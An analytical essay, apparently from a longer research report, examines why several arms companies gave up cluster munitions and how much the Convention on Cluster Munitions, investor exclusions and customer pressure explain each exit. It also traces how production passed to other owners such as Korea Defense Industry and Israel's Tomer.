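Neither study could have detected a small effect. Returns on a few dozen shares vary too much to reveal an extra half a percentage point a year, which would be $60 million for a company worth $12 billion. But the theory gives little reason to expect even that much. The Norwegian fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares, and in Merton's formula exclusion by an investor of that size costs our example company about $5,000 a year. Other investors copy the fund's list, which adds to its influence, but they would have to do so on an enormous scale to change the result.

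### Selling shares and refusing services

Investors who sell their shares also give up their votes. Those who sell for ethical reasons are usually more troubled by the product than the buyers are, so the company ends up with owners who are less likely to object. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore recommend that investors keep their shares, or buy more, and use their votes to change the company, much as the committee on Norway's fund has now proposed. That works only if the managers listen, and a shareholder who has promised never to sell can't pressure them by threatening to do so.

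Of the $31 billion in the 2017 report, $14.5 billion was shares and bonds that investors owned or managed, $9.3 billion was underwriting and $7 billion was loans. A little over half of the total was therefore loans and underwriting that banks had provided directly to the companies.

Suppose a company renews a $1 billion loan and pays an extra tenth of a percentage point because some of its usual banks refuse to take part. The extra interest is $1 million a year, almost thirty times the cost of losing a tenth of its potential shareholders in the earlier example. That is still a minor expense for a company worth $12 billion, and the company pays it only if the remaining banks can charge more.

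The American companies had plenty of other banks to borrow from. The five largest lenders to the 2017 producers were JPMorgan Chase, Bank of America, Mitsubishi UFJ, Citigroup and US Bancorp. Together they had lent $2.8 billion, and only Mitsubishi UFJ was from a member state. Berk and van Binsbergen argue that this is true of new investment in general. If one investor refuses to finance a profitable project, someone else will.

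Refusing finance has more effect when the investor offers something that the company can't get elsewhere. In *A model of strategic sustainable investment* (2024), a privately owned company that cares only about its financial results cuts its emissions to attract an investor who wants them cut, and it has to do so for some time before any money arrives. Similarly, under the Norwegian fund's old rules, a company had to stop production before the fund would consider buying its shares again. But the model leaves out commercial investors who would fund the company whatever it did, and Textron had many of those.

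Insurance and everyday banking might be harder to replace than shareholders. An explosives maker needs liability cover, a bank account to receive payments, and often a bank guarantee before a foreign government will sign a contract. Far fewer firms provide these services than buy shares, and an insurer could stop a factory by withdrawing, which a shareholder cannot do by selling. The PAX totals don't list these services separately, so they don't show whether any cluster munitions maker lost its insurer or its bank.

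On this evidence, a higher cost of capital is very unlikely to have made a company drop a weapon that was still selling well. But a company whose orders were already running out had little profit left to protect, so a slightly more expensive loan, or the trouble of explaining the weapon to one European investor after another, might have been reason enough to stop making it.

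## Five companies that gave up cluster munitions

If a higher cost of capital did not make arms makers drop cluster munitions, other pressures must have. Stop Explosive Investments' *Arms companies that have ceased the production of cluster munitions* lists six makers from countries outside the convention that stopped between 2009 and 2018: Textron, Orbital ATK, Lockheed Martin and L-3 Communications in the United States, Roketsan in Türkiye, and Singapore Technologies Engineering. It also lists Hanwha of South Korea and Elbit Systems of Israel as having apparently stopped. Textron, Orbital ATK, Singapore Technologies Engineering, Hanwha and Elbit left enough of a record to compare their reasons.

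### Customers in member states

The convention can reduce a producer's sales in two ways. It bars its members from buying cluster munitions, and it may also make them reluctant to buy other things from the same company, such as howitzers, trucks or helicopters. A company that makes cluster shells for one army and armoured vehicles for ten might drop the shells to protect its vehicle sales.

Losing a customer can cost an arms company far more than losing investors, although campaigners often mention the two together. When a fund sells its shares, another investor buys them and the company keeps its business. If a defence ministry turns a company down, the company loses the contract and usually decades of spare parts and upgrades, and few other ministries can take its place. By Merton's formula, a $12 billion company loses about $36,000 a year if a tenth of investors refuse to own it. Defence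 Technology Review's *Hanwha’s Chunmoo MRLS builds following in Europe* (2026) puts Norway's 2026 order for Hanwha rocket launchers at $922 million. At a 10 percent profit margin, losing an order that size would cost a company about $92 million.

The convention does not require members to avoid the other products of a company that makes cluster munitions. Any reluctance to buy them has to come from procurement officials, parliaments or newspapers, so it should leave traces, such as a question in a tender, a failed bid or a minister having to explain a purchase.

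### Textron

Textron's bomb, the CBU-105 Sensor Fuzed Weapon, owed much of its market to American rules limiting duds. In 2001 Defense Secretary William Cohen ordered that submunitions produced from 2005 on must fail less than 1 percent of the time. In December 2007 Congress applied the same limit to exports. It also required foreign buyers to promise that they would use the weapons only against clearly defined military targets, away from civilians. In June 2008 Defense Secretary Robert Gates ordered American forces to stop using cluster munitions that exceeded this limit by the end of 2018.

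The Trump administration cancelled that deadline thirteen months before it arrived. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *United States Cluster Munition Ban Policy* describes the November 2017 directive, which let commanders go on using old stocks. Newly purchased munitions had to leave no more than 1 percent duds, have submunitions with certain electronic safety features, or comply with the Convention on Cluster Munitions.

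The convention cannot explain Cohen's order, which came more than five years before the Oslo talks. It probably helps explain Gates's order, which he signed three weeks after the Dublin conference adopted the text, when Washington needed an alternative to offer its allies. In a 2017 directive, the Pentagon used the convention as one possible test for new weapons and removed the strictest limit on old ones.

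The 1 percent rule helped Textron at first. In 2011 the Pentagon's arms sales agency identified the Sensor Fuzed Weapon as the only American cluster munition reliable enough to export, so Textron had no American competitor abroad. It needed foreign buyers because the United States, which already owned about 3,100 of the bombs in 2004, last budgeted money for new cluster munitions in 2007. *Textron to Halt Cluster Bomb Production* (Abramson and Jensen 2016) lists India, Oman, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Arab Emirates as the countries to which Washington then announced sales. None of them has joined the convention, so the treaty took away none of Textron's actual customers, though it presumably closed Europe to the bomb.

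The trouble came from one of those customers, Saudi Arabia. Under a 2013 contract, Textron was to make 1,300 of the bombs for the country by the end of 2015. Saudi forces began using them in Yemen that year, the first documented use by any foreign buyer. Human Rights Watch (2016) found the bombs at the sites of at least six airstrikes. They are built to destroy armoured vehicles, but its researchers saw no sign of any at those sites. One casing, from a strike near a cement factory, carried Textron's name and a manufacturing date of July 2012. In May 2016 the White House stopped transfers of the bombs to Saudi Arabia without announcing it.

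On 16 June the House of Representatives voted 216 to 204 against an amendment that would have written the suspension into law. The Pentagon had lobbied against it, and during the debate Representative Rodney Frelinghuysen relayed the Pentagon's objection that the measure "would stigmatize cluster munitions, which are legitimate weapons with clear military utility", as The Intercept's *Worried About “Stigmatizing” Cluster Bombs, House Approves More Sales to Saudi Arabia* (2016) reported. The Pentagon evidently thought the weapons' reputation affected whether it could keep using and selling them.

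Textron announced its exit on 30 August 2016. It told investors in its *Form 8-K* (2016), a notice that American companies must file about major events, that it would stop production "in light of reduced orders". It explained that sales had relied on foreign customers and needed approval from the executive branch and Congress, which "the current political environment" made difficult to get. The filing does not mention the convention, campaigners or investors' objections.

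In the same filing, Textron expected a charge of $110 million to $140 million for reorganising the whole group, which included merging its lawnmower and golf cart businesses. It did not say how much of the charge came from giving up the bomb. Even the full amount was only about 1 percent of the group's yearly revenue, which Textron put at $13.4 billion for 2015.

Demand for Textron's CBU-105 was already weak when the White House acted. The company had few orders left, and the government had last notified Congress of a planned sale ten months earlier, in July 2015. Still, a company determined to keep making the bomb had reasons to wait. Textron was the only American supplier, a presidential election was ten weeks away, and the next administration was friendlier to Saudi Arabia and relaxed the Pentagon's own rules. Textron completed its last delivery in 2017 and did not restart the line.

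Investors had objected for much longer without success. In 2008 Norway's Council on Ethics adopted the new convention's definition of a cluster munition and, on that basis, recommended excluding Textron from the Government Pension Fund. According to the Norwegian government's *Cluster weapons manufacturer excluded from the Government Pension Fund*, Textron had said that its bomb met several of the convention's criteria for acceptable weapons, but not all of them. Textron thus lost a shareholder almost at once because of the treaty's text, but it went on making the bomb for eight more years.

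Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch, who helped lead the campaign, gives the treaty a much larger role. Her *Statement during the Open Society Foundations' Event* traces the story from talks between her colleagues and Textron in about 2006, through years of questions from activists, analysts and journalists, to protests in Providence, where Textron has its headquarters. Protesters there brought a petition with more than 3,000 signatures, and in April 2016 three of them chained themselves to the front doors. Wareham called the existence of the treaty "crucial", "even if Textron will never admit it".

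She may be right about the campaign, which would have had less to organise around without a treaty. But the suspension of Saudi sales comes closest to explaining the date of the exit, and it was based on American export law, which already forbade use among civilians. Even without the convention, evidence of civilian deaths in Yemen would probably have made the bomb hard to sell in 2016.

Other American makers seem to have stopped for lack of orders. The Council on Ethics recommended lifting the exclusion of L-3 in 2010, Raytheon in 2016 and General Dynamics in 2019, and the Pentagon had bought no new cluster munitions in the meantime. Textron lasted longer because it had foreign customers, and it stopped when it could no longer count on being able to supply them.

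No American company took over the bomb. In a note to clients quoted by Defense Daily, the defence analyst Byron Callan wrote that the United States and its allies would still need something like it, but that a weapon with a single warhead would be better for export. The Army was already moving that way. Production of a rocket warhead that holds 160,000 tungsten fragments and no submunitions began in 2015. The 1 percent rule would have allowed a more reliable submunition, so the Army had another reason for the change, perhaps that several European countries whose armies fire the same rocket belong to the convention. Between 2019 and 2021 the Army also bought 3,676 BONUS shells from Sweden for $209 million. BONUS attacks vehicles from above, much as Textron's bomb did, and the convention permits it. These purchases are better evidence of the treaty's influence on American arms than the end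 of Textron's line.

### Orbital ATK and Northrop Grumman

Orbital ATK made a key component for Textron's bomb. Stop Explosive Investments reported that Orbital ATK wrote to PAX in 2017 to say it had ended production and made its final delivery to Textron in 2016. Textron was closing the line, so Orbital ATK would have lost this work regardless of its views on cluster munitions. The campaign can better explain why Orbital ATK wrote the letter than why it stopped production. The company also informed some of its investors and banks, which it probably would not have done if none of them had been asking.

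The announcement did not bring back every investor. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the Council on Ethics had concluded in 2013 that the company, then called Alliant Techsystems, and Lockheed Martin no longer produced cluster munitions. It said both should stay excluded, however, because they made key components for nuclear weapons. PAX, by contrast, kept the company on its list of cluster munitions producers until 2018.

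Northrop Grumman then bought Orbital ATK and took over its Pentagon contract to test how long stored cluster munitions would remain usable. In January 2021 it announced that it would leave the contract. Northrop did not make cluster munitions, so it was not giving up production, but its decision is still useful evidence because the government was willing to keep paying for the work. Human Rights Watch quoted the chief executive, Kathy Warden, as saying that the company had to be "thoughtful about potential human rights implications".

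The remaining explanation for that decision is the company's reputation among investors and employees. Falling orders and customers in member states can't explain it, because the customer was the Pentagon, which wanted the testing done. Leaving the contract would not satisfy funds that also avoid nuclear weapons, but it could satisfy the many European investors that exclude only weapons that treaties ban outright.

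The contract must have been tiny for a company with more than $30 billion in yearly sales. Giving it up had no visible effect on the stockpile, and in July 2023 the Biden administration decided to send old American cluster shells to Ukraine.

### Singapore Technologies Engineering

Singapore Technologies Engineering (ST Engineering) gave up cluster munitions over seven years. In November 2008, weeks before the convention opened for signature, Singapore declared an indefinite moratorium on exporting cluster munitions. In May 2010 the company told the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor that it did not make mines or cluster munitions "for export", which left open whether it made them for Singapore's own forces. Its products had included a 155-millimetre shell with 64 submunitions and a mortar round with 25.

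In November 2015 the chief executive, Tan Pheng Hock, wrote to PAX that the company was "now no longer in the business" of designing, producing or selling either weapon or its key components. Stop Explosive Investments reported this in *Singapore Technologies Engineering stops production of cluster munitions*. ST Engineering later stated in its own *Our Management Approach to Sustainability* (2017) that "as a responsible military technology manufacturer" it does not design, produce or sell these weapons.

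Tan's reason, quoted in the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Singapore Cluster Munition Ban Policy*, was that "we often get asked by the investment community" about cluster munitions. He was writing to the organisation that had urged investors to ask, so he had some motive to please it. But he claimed only that investors kept asking, not that their questions had cost the company money. That is believable, and it fits the small effect that exclusion has on a company's cost of capital.

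ST Engineering probably had no orders for cluster munitions that would have made it worth the trouble of answering questions about them. The export moratorium had left Singapore's armed forces as its only possible customer, and in 2016 a government representative said that Singapore did not intend to replace its cluster munitions as they expired. As the company's largest shareholder, the government could presumably have kept production going if the army had needed it. Singapore has never promised not to produce cluster munitions again, and in 2021 it still called a complete ban "counterproductive".

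The company's sales to Britain count against the idea that it gave up cluster munitions for fear of losing other business. Britain signed the convention in early December 2008. On 18 December, Defense Daily reported, ST Engineering announced a British contract for armoured tracked vehicles, which The Engineer valued at about £150 million. Britain needed the vehicles urgently, which may have overridden any doubts, but ST Engineering still made cluster munitions for its own government at the time. In 2026, after the company had stopped making them, Britain chose it again, this time for grenades worth £65.8 million over five years, according to The Firearm Blog's *ST Engineering Wins $88 Million UK 40mm Grenade Contract*.

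The exit did bring back one shareholder. Norges Bank Investment Management, which manages the Norwegian fund, readmitted the company after receiving confirmation that all such work had ended, according to its *Decision to revoke exclusion of company from the Government Pension Fund Global*.

### Hanwha

Hanwha is a South Korean conglomerate that makes howitzers, rocket launchers, chemicals and solar panels. The Norwegian fund excluded it in 2008 over cluster munitions, but Hanwha kept its submunition business for another twelve years. On 30 July 2020, it announced that it would move the business into a new company, Korea Defense Industry (KDI).

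Hanwha gave reputation and finance as its public reasons for the spin-off. Hwang reported in *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Spins Off Dispersed Munitions Business in Defense Sector* that the company expected the move to remove uncertainty about "global safety and environmental standards", raise the value of its brand and increase shareholder value. Hwang added that investors increasingly considered environmental and social information when deciding where to put their money.

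Hanwha first intended to keep KDI as a subsidiary. That would have done little to get Hanwha off exclusion lists such as Norway's, which also count weapons made by companies that the parent controls, so it sold KDI instead. According to Park's *Hanwha Co., Ltd. Sells Stake in Cluster Munitions Business (Comprehensive)*, Hanwha sold 312,000 of KDI's 400,000 shares, or 78 percent, for 7.8 billion won to a vehicle set up mainly by the employees who were moving to KDI. It gave those employees the remaining shares as part of their compensation. At that price, the whole business, with about 220 staff, was worth 10 billion won, or roughly $9 million at the time.

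Unlike ST Engineering, Hanwha gave up a business that could still operate, since South Korea's army wanted the weapons and KDI went on developing rockets under its new owners. A lack of work therefore doesn't explain the exit, and the Korean press offered two other reasons. Hwang's *Kim Dong-kwan Accelerates ESG Management* reported that Hanwha had decided to sell because the business put it at a disadvantage in overseas sales. The Asia Business Daily's *Hanwha Aero to Produce Cheonmu Guided Missiles in Poland* emphasised the fear that cluster munitions would make it harder for the group to seek investment in Europe, though it also reported that the campaigns had hindered South Korean arms exports.

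A little direct evidence supports the financial reason. Hwang wrote that Hanwha Solutions, the group's solar and chemicals company, tried to do business with Dutch financial firms in 2018 but gave up. The Netherlands had banned its financial firms from lending to cluster munitions makers in 2013. Hwang did not say explicitly that the law was the obstacle, but it is the most likely one. If so, a financing ban hindered a company whose only connection to weapons was its parent.

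The size of Hanwha's European sales makes the customer explanation plausible too. In September 2026 Croatia agreed to buy 18 of Hanwha's Chunmoo rocket launchers for about 640 billion won (Kim 2026, *Hanwha Aero Signs Contract to Export 18 Cheonmu Systems to Croatia*). That figure is revenue, while the 10 billion won for KDI was the price of all the company's shares, so profit is a better comparison. If Hanwha keeps 10 percent, it will earn 64 billion won from the Croatian contract, more than six times the price of KDI. On those numbers, giving KDI away would have made sense if keeping it had meant even a one-in-six chance of losing a contract that size.

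The rest of the European business is even larger. Poland has signed contracts worth 7.2 trillion won for Chunmoo missiles since 2022. Estonia has also bought the launcher, and Norway ordered 16 in January 2026. Poland and Estonia are outside the convention, so they could have bought from a cluster munitions maker without embarrassment. Norway and Croatia are state parties, and Norway organised the talks that produced the treaty.

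No public record appears to show that Norway or Croatia asked Hanwha about cluster munitions. The argument in Norway was about range, delivery time and cost. The launcher had to hit targets up to 500 kilometres away, and Hanwha offered the fastest delivery, according to newspaper reporting cited in The Star's *Norway parliament approves $2 billion artillery plan* (2026). Some members of parliament wanted to develop a European missile instead, but officials thought that would take too long and cost too much. Kim's report on the Croatian contract covers the price, the launcher's range and future defence cooperation.

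That silence is weak evidence, because officials in Oslo had no reason to raise the matter. Hanwha had sold KDI more than five years earlier, and the Norwegian fund had readmitted Hanwha in 2021, after the Council on Ethics confirmed in its *Recommendation to revoke the exclusion of Hanwha Corp* (2021) that the company no longer made cluster munitions.

An earlier Norwegian purchase is a better test. In 2017 Norway ordered 24 K9 howitzers from Hanwha. They arrived in 2019 and 2020 (Fiorenza 2022). Hanwha still made cluster munitions throughout that period, and Norway's own sovereign wealth fund refused to hold its shares. If the country that led the campaign for the convention was willing to buy from Hanwha, other members probably would not have objected much either.

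A launcher might have been harder to sell than a howitzer, however. Chunmoo can fire unguided rockets that scatter submunitions, and Hanwha made those rockets under an American licence from 2002 to 2011. A Norwegian minister would have found it harder to justify buying the launcher from a company that still made cluster rockets for it. Hanwha's worry about overseas sales was therefore reasonable, even though no member state is known to have turned it down.

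The timing of the later sales can't settle the question. Australia, another state party, signed its first contract for Hanwha howitzers in 2021, a year after the exit (Janes gives the date). That contract was worth A$1 billion, and a later order for infantry fighting vehicles was worth A$5 billion to A$7 billion, according to figures given to the Parliament of Victoria. But Hanwha was competitive on price and speed, and after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, European governments looked for suppliers that could deliver artillery quickly. Hanwha would probably have sold a great deal in those years anyway.

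The Council on Ethics recommended excluding Poongsan, another South Korean company, over cluster munitions in 2006 and has never recommended readmitting it. Poongsan and Hanwha had the same government, sold to the same army and faced the same recommendation, but only Hanwha gave up cluster munitions. Hanwha wanted to sell heavy weapons and solar panels across Europe, whereas Poongsan mostly makes ammunition and copper products and probably had less to gain there. Two companies can't prove a rule, but the difference fits the idea that a company's other business abroad, rather than exclusion by investors alone, decides whether it gives up the weapon.

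### Elbit Systems

Elbit, a listed Israeli arms maker, became a producer of cluster munitions in late 2018, when it completed its purchase of IMI Systems, a state-owned company that had made them for decades. Within weeks, HSBC and other financial institutions announced that they would divest from Elbit. By early January 2019 the Israeli press was reporting that Elbit would end IMI's cluster munitions work, and Elbit soon confirmed it, according to Stop Explosive Investments' *Elbit Systems confirms cluster munitions exit*.

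Elbit's takeover of IMI is the closest thing in the record to an experiment, because the owner changed while the factory, products and home government stayed the same. When the state owned IMI, it had no outside shareholders, so banks that knew what it made had no shares to sell. Under Elbit, it gave up cluster munitions in about two months. Orders are very unlikely to have collapsed in that time, and there was no scandal like the one in Yemen.

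HSBC's withdrawal alone can't have forced Elbit's decision, because one bank's holding is far too small to change a company's cost of capital. Elbit may have wanted to stop the withdrawals before other investors joined in. It was also still absorbing IMI, which made it a convenient time to close a production line. HSBC's motives may have been mixed too, since pro-Palestinian groups had been pressing it to drop Elbit for other reasons. Still, the speed of the response is hard to explain without the norm against cluster munitions, because institutions such as HSBC had rules against the weapons that applied as soon as Elbit bought IMI.

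Elbit's promise was less firm than the announcement suggests. The company wrote to PAX that its munitions work would follow "applicable international conventions or US law", and it named the Convention on Cluster Munitions. But the convention does not strictly apply to an Israeli company, and American law allows weapons that the convention bans. PAX welcomed the statement but said it would look for more information about particular IMI products.

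Doubts have since centred on the M999, an Israeli-designed artillery shell that the US Army has approved as a replacement for its old cluster shells. To be exempt from the convention, a weapon of this kind must contain fewer than ten submunitions, each weighing more than four kilograms. The M999 releases nine antipersonnel submunitions, but they cannot be heavy enough, because nine would have to weigh more than 36 kilograms and a complete 155-millimetre shell weighs less than 50. The convention therefore bans the M999, and a company that followed the convention could not make it. The Israeli Ministry of Defence, which is not bound by Elbit's promise, is helping to supply the American programme. Israel's 2025 contract to make cluster munitions for the United States means that production in Israel has continued since Elbit's announcement, whoever now does the work.

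Elbit also has much to sell in member states. The Netherlands and Denmark, both state parties, have bought its PULS rocket launcher, and Shephard Media's *Norway opts for Hanwha’s Chunmoo for long-range fires under $2 billion deal* treats Norway and Poland as exceptions for choosing neither PULS nor the American HIMARS. Those sales all came after Elbit's exit from cluster munitions, but the prospect of them may have influenced its decision. Since then, its political trouble with customers in member states has been about Israel's conduct. In June 2024, for example, the Australian minister Conroy had to defend a subcontract under which Elbit builds turrets for Hanwha's vehicles, and he insisted that Australia was not sending weapons to Israel (Conroy 2024, *Greens Misinformation on Weapons Exports*).

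### How much the convention explains

The table grades how much the convention, the campaign organised around it and the investor rules that copy its definition influenced each decision. "Little" means that the company probably would have made the decision at about the same time without them, "some" that the convention helped but another cause was stronger, and "much" that the company probably would not have. I count the loss of customers in member states only as something the companies feared, since no member government is known to have refused to buy these companies' other products.

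| Company and year | What it gave up | Best-supported pressure | How much the convention explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textron, 2016 | A bomb with few new orders and a suspended customer | The American halt to Saudi transfers after civilian harm in Yemen | Some |
| Orbital ATK, 2016 | Parts for Textron's bomb | Textron's closure of the line | Little |
| Northrop Grumman, 2021 | A small but paid testing contract | Reputation among investors and employees | Much, though the company was not a producer |
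| ST Engineering, 2015 | Probably no orders at all | Repeated questions from investors | Little for the end of production, much for the public statement |
| Hanwha, 2020 | A working business worth about 10 billion won | Fear of losing finance and sales in Europe | Much |
| Elbit, 2019 | IMI's cluster munitions work, value unknown | Withdrawal by HSBC and other institutions | Much for the promise, uncertain for production |

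## Production that passed to other owners

Among the producers that gave up cluster munitions, the convention most influenced the decisions of Hanwha and Elbit. Both made weapons that an army still wanted, and other companies now make them. This is displacement, in which production passes to another owner or country after a company exits. Displacement can leave the world with as many banned weapons as before, even when the company has done everything a campaign asked.

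Displacement is least disruptive when only the owner changes and the same staff keep working in the same factories, as when Hanwha sold its submunition business. In Israel, Elbit stopped production and another Israeli company took up the design. An army can also turn to a foreign supplier. In 2025, when no American company was making cluster munitions, the US Army bought that company's shell.

New production counts as displacement only if something connects it to the company that left, such as its design, its workers or its customers. Rising production elsewhere is not enough, because Chinese factories would very likely be making cluster munitions even if Textron had not stopped.

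### Owners beyond the reach of investors

An exclusion list works only on companies whose shares or bonds an investor could otherwise buy. Korea Defense Industry (KDI), which took over Hanwha's business, was sold to its own employees and a vehicle set up mainly by them, so pension funds have no KDI shares to refuse. PAX and Norway's Council on Ethics left such companies off their lists, so after the sale investors' lists of producers could get shorter without any factory closing.

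The new owners also have different motives. Hanwha could give up a small product to protect its howitzer and solar panel businesses, whereas KDI's employees, who own the company, would have had to give up much of its business. Financing bans can still affect a private firm because it needs loans and insurance. But KDI can borrow in South Korea, which has no such ban, and its main customer is the South Korean army.

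State-owned makers are harder for campaigners to influence. Tomer, the company that now makes the Israeli shell, belongs entirely to the Israeli government. The Jerusalem Post's *State-owned weapons tech company Tomer gets off to flying start* put its 2019 sales at $94 million and reported that the defence ministry had approved $290 million to refurbish its equipment. That funding did not need a bank's agreement. Tomer will also pay the government half of its profits as a dividend, according to Calcalist's *Israel’s secret missile engine supplier is doing so well*, so the government gains when the company does well. State ownership helps campaigners only where the state supports a ban, as Norway did when it owned most of Dyno Nobel's parent company.

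### Korea Defense Industry

Hanwha invited only selected bidders, and the employees' vehicle won. Park doesn't name the other bidders. Any large defence group that bought the business would have faced the same trouble with European investors as Hanwha, which may be why the employees got it for so little.

The rocket programme was already under way when KDI took it over. Hanwha had wanted to extend the range of the rockets it made under an American licence. The United States refused to let it build on the licensed technology, so South Korea decided to develop its own rocket, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Russia's Stockpile of 'Crime Bullets'... Does Our Military Have Them Too?* The licensing dispute, not the sale, therefore led to the Korean design.

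Yang, a reporter who visited KDI's fuze factory in Gumi, writes in *The Secret Behind Cheonmu Missile's 0.1% Failure Rate* that each Chunmoo cluster rocket releases about 500 submunitions, more than fifty times the nine that the convention allows. The factory can make 12,000 fuzes a day. If most are submunition fuzes, as seems likely from the volume, that is enough for about 24 rockets, or two full loads for a launcher.

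KDI said that only 0.1 percent of the submunitions failed when it test-fired the rocket in Israel. At that rate, a launcher's full load of 12 rockets would leave about six duds. The Intercept's *Pentagon Inks Massive $200 Million Deal to Buy Controversial Cluster Weapons* (2026) reports that the manufacturer of Israel's M85 had also promised a "hazardous dud" rate below 0.1 percent. The M85's actual failure rate in Lebanon was about 10 percent, and at that rate the same 12 rockets would leave 600 duds.

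KDI has grown quickly. The Asia Business Daily's *Korea Defense Industry to Invest 220 Billion Won* (2025) gives its sales as 291.7 billion won in 2024 and an expected 603.5 billion in 2025, and reports that it was mass-producing 230-millimetre guided and unguided rockets, fuzes and warheads. In December 2025 KDI agreed with local authorities to build a plant in the city of Yeongju by 2031 for 220 billion won, about 22 times the value of the whole company at the 2020 sale price. There appears to be no public record of a later change of ownership.

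These figures cover the whole company, which also makes drones and engineering munitions, so they don't show how many cluster rockets it produces. Some of the growth may come from parts for guided missiles, which a state party could lawfully buy. But the company began with about 220 staff and plans to add 400 jobs, so losing its conglomerate parent has plainly not hurt it much.

Exports are less certain. South Korea has no moratorium on exporting cluster munitions, and Bizhankook's *'Cluster Munitions,' the Forbidden Weapon in the Spotlight* reported in 2024 that KDI and Poongsan were receiving many enquiries from Eastern Europe and the Middle East. No contract for KDI's cluster rockets seems to have been made public since. Hanwha makes no cluster munitions but still sells the Chunmoo, the launcher that fires KDI's rockets. Foreign armies can buy the launcher from Hanwha and then, if their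 governments allow it, ask KDI for the rockets.

### Tomer and the US Army's new shell

Israel created Tomer to keep the technology for large rocket engines in state hands when it decided to privatise IMI Systems, not to preserve a cluster munition. According to Globes' *Explosion near Beit Shemesh puts Tomer in the spotlight*, the state founded the company in 2015 around two IMI plants, and the transfer of operations sped up in March 2018, after the state had agreed to sell IMI to Elbit. Tomer's main work was and still is rocket propulsion.

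Elbit acquired the M999, an artillery shell that IMI had developed after the bad publicity over Lebanon, along with the rest of IMI. In October 2020 Elbit confirmed that it had stopped producing, selling and delivering the M999, according to Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*. Elbit may have kept making the shell for a time after the takeover. The Open Source Munitions Portal (2025), an online archive of weapon remnants, has an image of an M999 found in Lebanon, and The Guardian reported that Elbit had made the shell in 2019.

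The US Army already wanted the M999, and adopted it as the XM1208. In September 2025 it signed a contract with Tomer to make the shells in Israel and convert the technical drawings to American standards. The federal contract record, reproduced in HigherGov's *W15QKN25D0031*, shows $210.5 million committed and a ceiling of $829.1 million. The Army can place orders until September 2029 but doesn't have to order up to the ceiling. If it spreads the committed money over three years, as The Intercept reports, the contract will bring Tomer about $70 million a year, equal to about 40 percent of its recent yearly sales of $173 million.

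Tomer was the only bidder. The Army awarded the contract without competition under a "public interest" exception, using rules that Congress had loosened for purchases connected with Ukraine, Taiwan and Israel. According to The Intercept, the contract is the Pentagon's largest purchase from an Israeli company in 18 years of available records. The Army has to justify such an award in writing, but had not released the justification when The Intercept asked.

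Elbit may still be involved in producing the XM1208. The Intercept found that a 2024 Army munitions publication lists Elbit as a production partner for the shell, and neither Elbit nor the Army answered questions about it. The entry could date from when Elbit owned the design. It could also mean that Elbit supplies parts, which would contradict its 2020 statement. Elbit's earlier promise allowed for weapons that are legal under American law, as this shell is, so its lawyers could argue that it had kept that promise. The question remains open for investors whose rules cover key components.

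### The shell and the convention's five conditions

The M999 does not qualify for the convention's exemption because a weapon must meet all five conditions, and the M999's submunitions are too light. The Army has published enough about the XM1208 to check most of the other conditions.

| Condition | XM1208 | Met? |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than ten explosive submunitions | Nine | Yes |
| Each weighs more than four kilograms | Too light, because nine that heavy would take up most of the shell's weight | No |
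| Each detects and engages a single target object | Each bursts about 1.5 metres above the ground and scatters 1,200 tungsten fragments | No |
| Electronic self-destruction mechanism | Two of the four back-up fuzes are electronic | Probably |
| Electronic self-deactivating feature | Contains a thermal battery, a type that runs down soon after it starts | Unclear |

The XM1208 fails the treaty requirements on targeting as well as weight, although Army Times' *US Army wants to manufacture 30,000 155mm cluster shells per year* (2025) describes the Army as trying to fire several submunitions per shell without violating the treaties. The shell's proximity fuze measures height above the ground and doesn't detect targets such as tanks or trucks, and the Army wants the shell for enemies whose position it knows only roughly. The Army built it to satisfy the Pentagon's own policy, and says it does.

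The XM1208 carries nine submunitions, and the exemption stops applying at ten, which may be a coincidence. The shell leaves fewer duds than the ones it replaces. A hundred XM1208s carry 900 submunitions and would leave nine duds at a 1 percent failure rate, or 90 if they failed as often as the M85 did in Lebanon. A hundred old M483A1 shells would leave about 440 at 5 percent. Nobody has published a combat failure rate for the XM1208.

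### What changed when production moved

In South Korea, very little changed. Staff, factories and the development programme moved to KDI together, with no sign of a gap. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Korea, Republic of* reports that the government had required its forces to buy only cluster munitions with self-deactivation devices since 2008, so the demand for fewer duds also came before the sale. That requirement dates from the year states adopted the convention, and it may be the treaty's real influence on the Korean product.

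The US Army's plan to field Israel's M999 shell ran at least six years late. In October 2017 the M999 was one of three off-the-shelf or nearly finished munitions that the Army planned to use while it worked on a longer programme, along with an extended-range explosive shell and Sweden's BONUS. Fielding was due to start in 2018 or 2019 (Burke, 2017, *The king of battle gets stronger*). The Army did buy BONUS between 2019 and 2021. But in early 2024 an Army briefing from NDIA (2024), a defence industry association, still listed qualification of the American shell, the XM1208, among the Army's modernisation plans, and the production contract came 20 months later.

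Elbit's exit probably caused part of that delay. Elbit left just when the Army had hoped to receive the shells, and Tomer, which specialised in rocket engines, had to take over a munition it had not been selling. But BONUS had an easier path because the Army had already qualified it. The longer programme's own anti-armour shell, the XM1180, was also late, although no company is known to have left its development. Burke expected that development to finish in 2023 at the earliest, and the Army was still testing the shell in March 2024.

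The contract record gives no quantity, so we can't tell whether the move raised the price. With only one bidder, the Army was in a weak position to bargain, and it is also paying to adapt the drawings. It doesn't intend to depend on Tomer for long. In November 2025 it asked American manufacturers whether they could make 30,000 XM1208s a year, alone or together, as a step towards production in the United States. The notice, reproduced in SamSearch's *Projectile, 155 Millimeter* (2025), specifies a contractor-owned design but doesn't name the contractor. A publicly traded American firm that took the work would face the same investors' rules as Textron did, so the Army's choice of factory will be a good test of whether those rules still deter firms.

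The planned output is also modest. Making 30,000 XM1208s a year would add about 6 percent to US artillery shell production, which is about 40,000 a month. The number of submunitions matters more to civilians than that percentage, and one year's production would contain 270,000.

### Whether the exits lowered world supply

Production is not disappearing. The campaign's researchers found evidence of new production in nine countries in 2026. Their longer list, which includes countries that only keep the option to produce, grew from 16 countries to 17 when they added Myanmar, according to a news release on Public (2024), and then to 18 with Ukraine. Handicap International explains that Ukraine joined the list because of newly examined evidence of a 2019 missile test, so its addition doesn't reflect a new factory.

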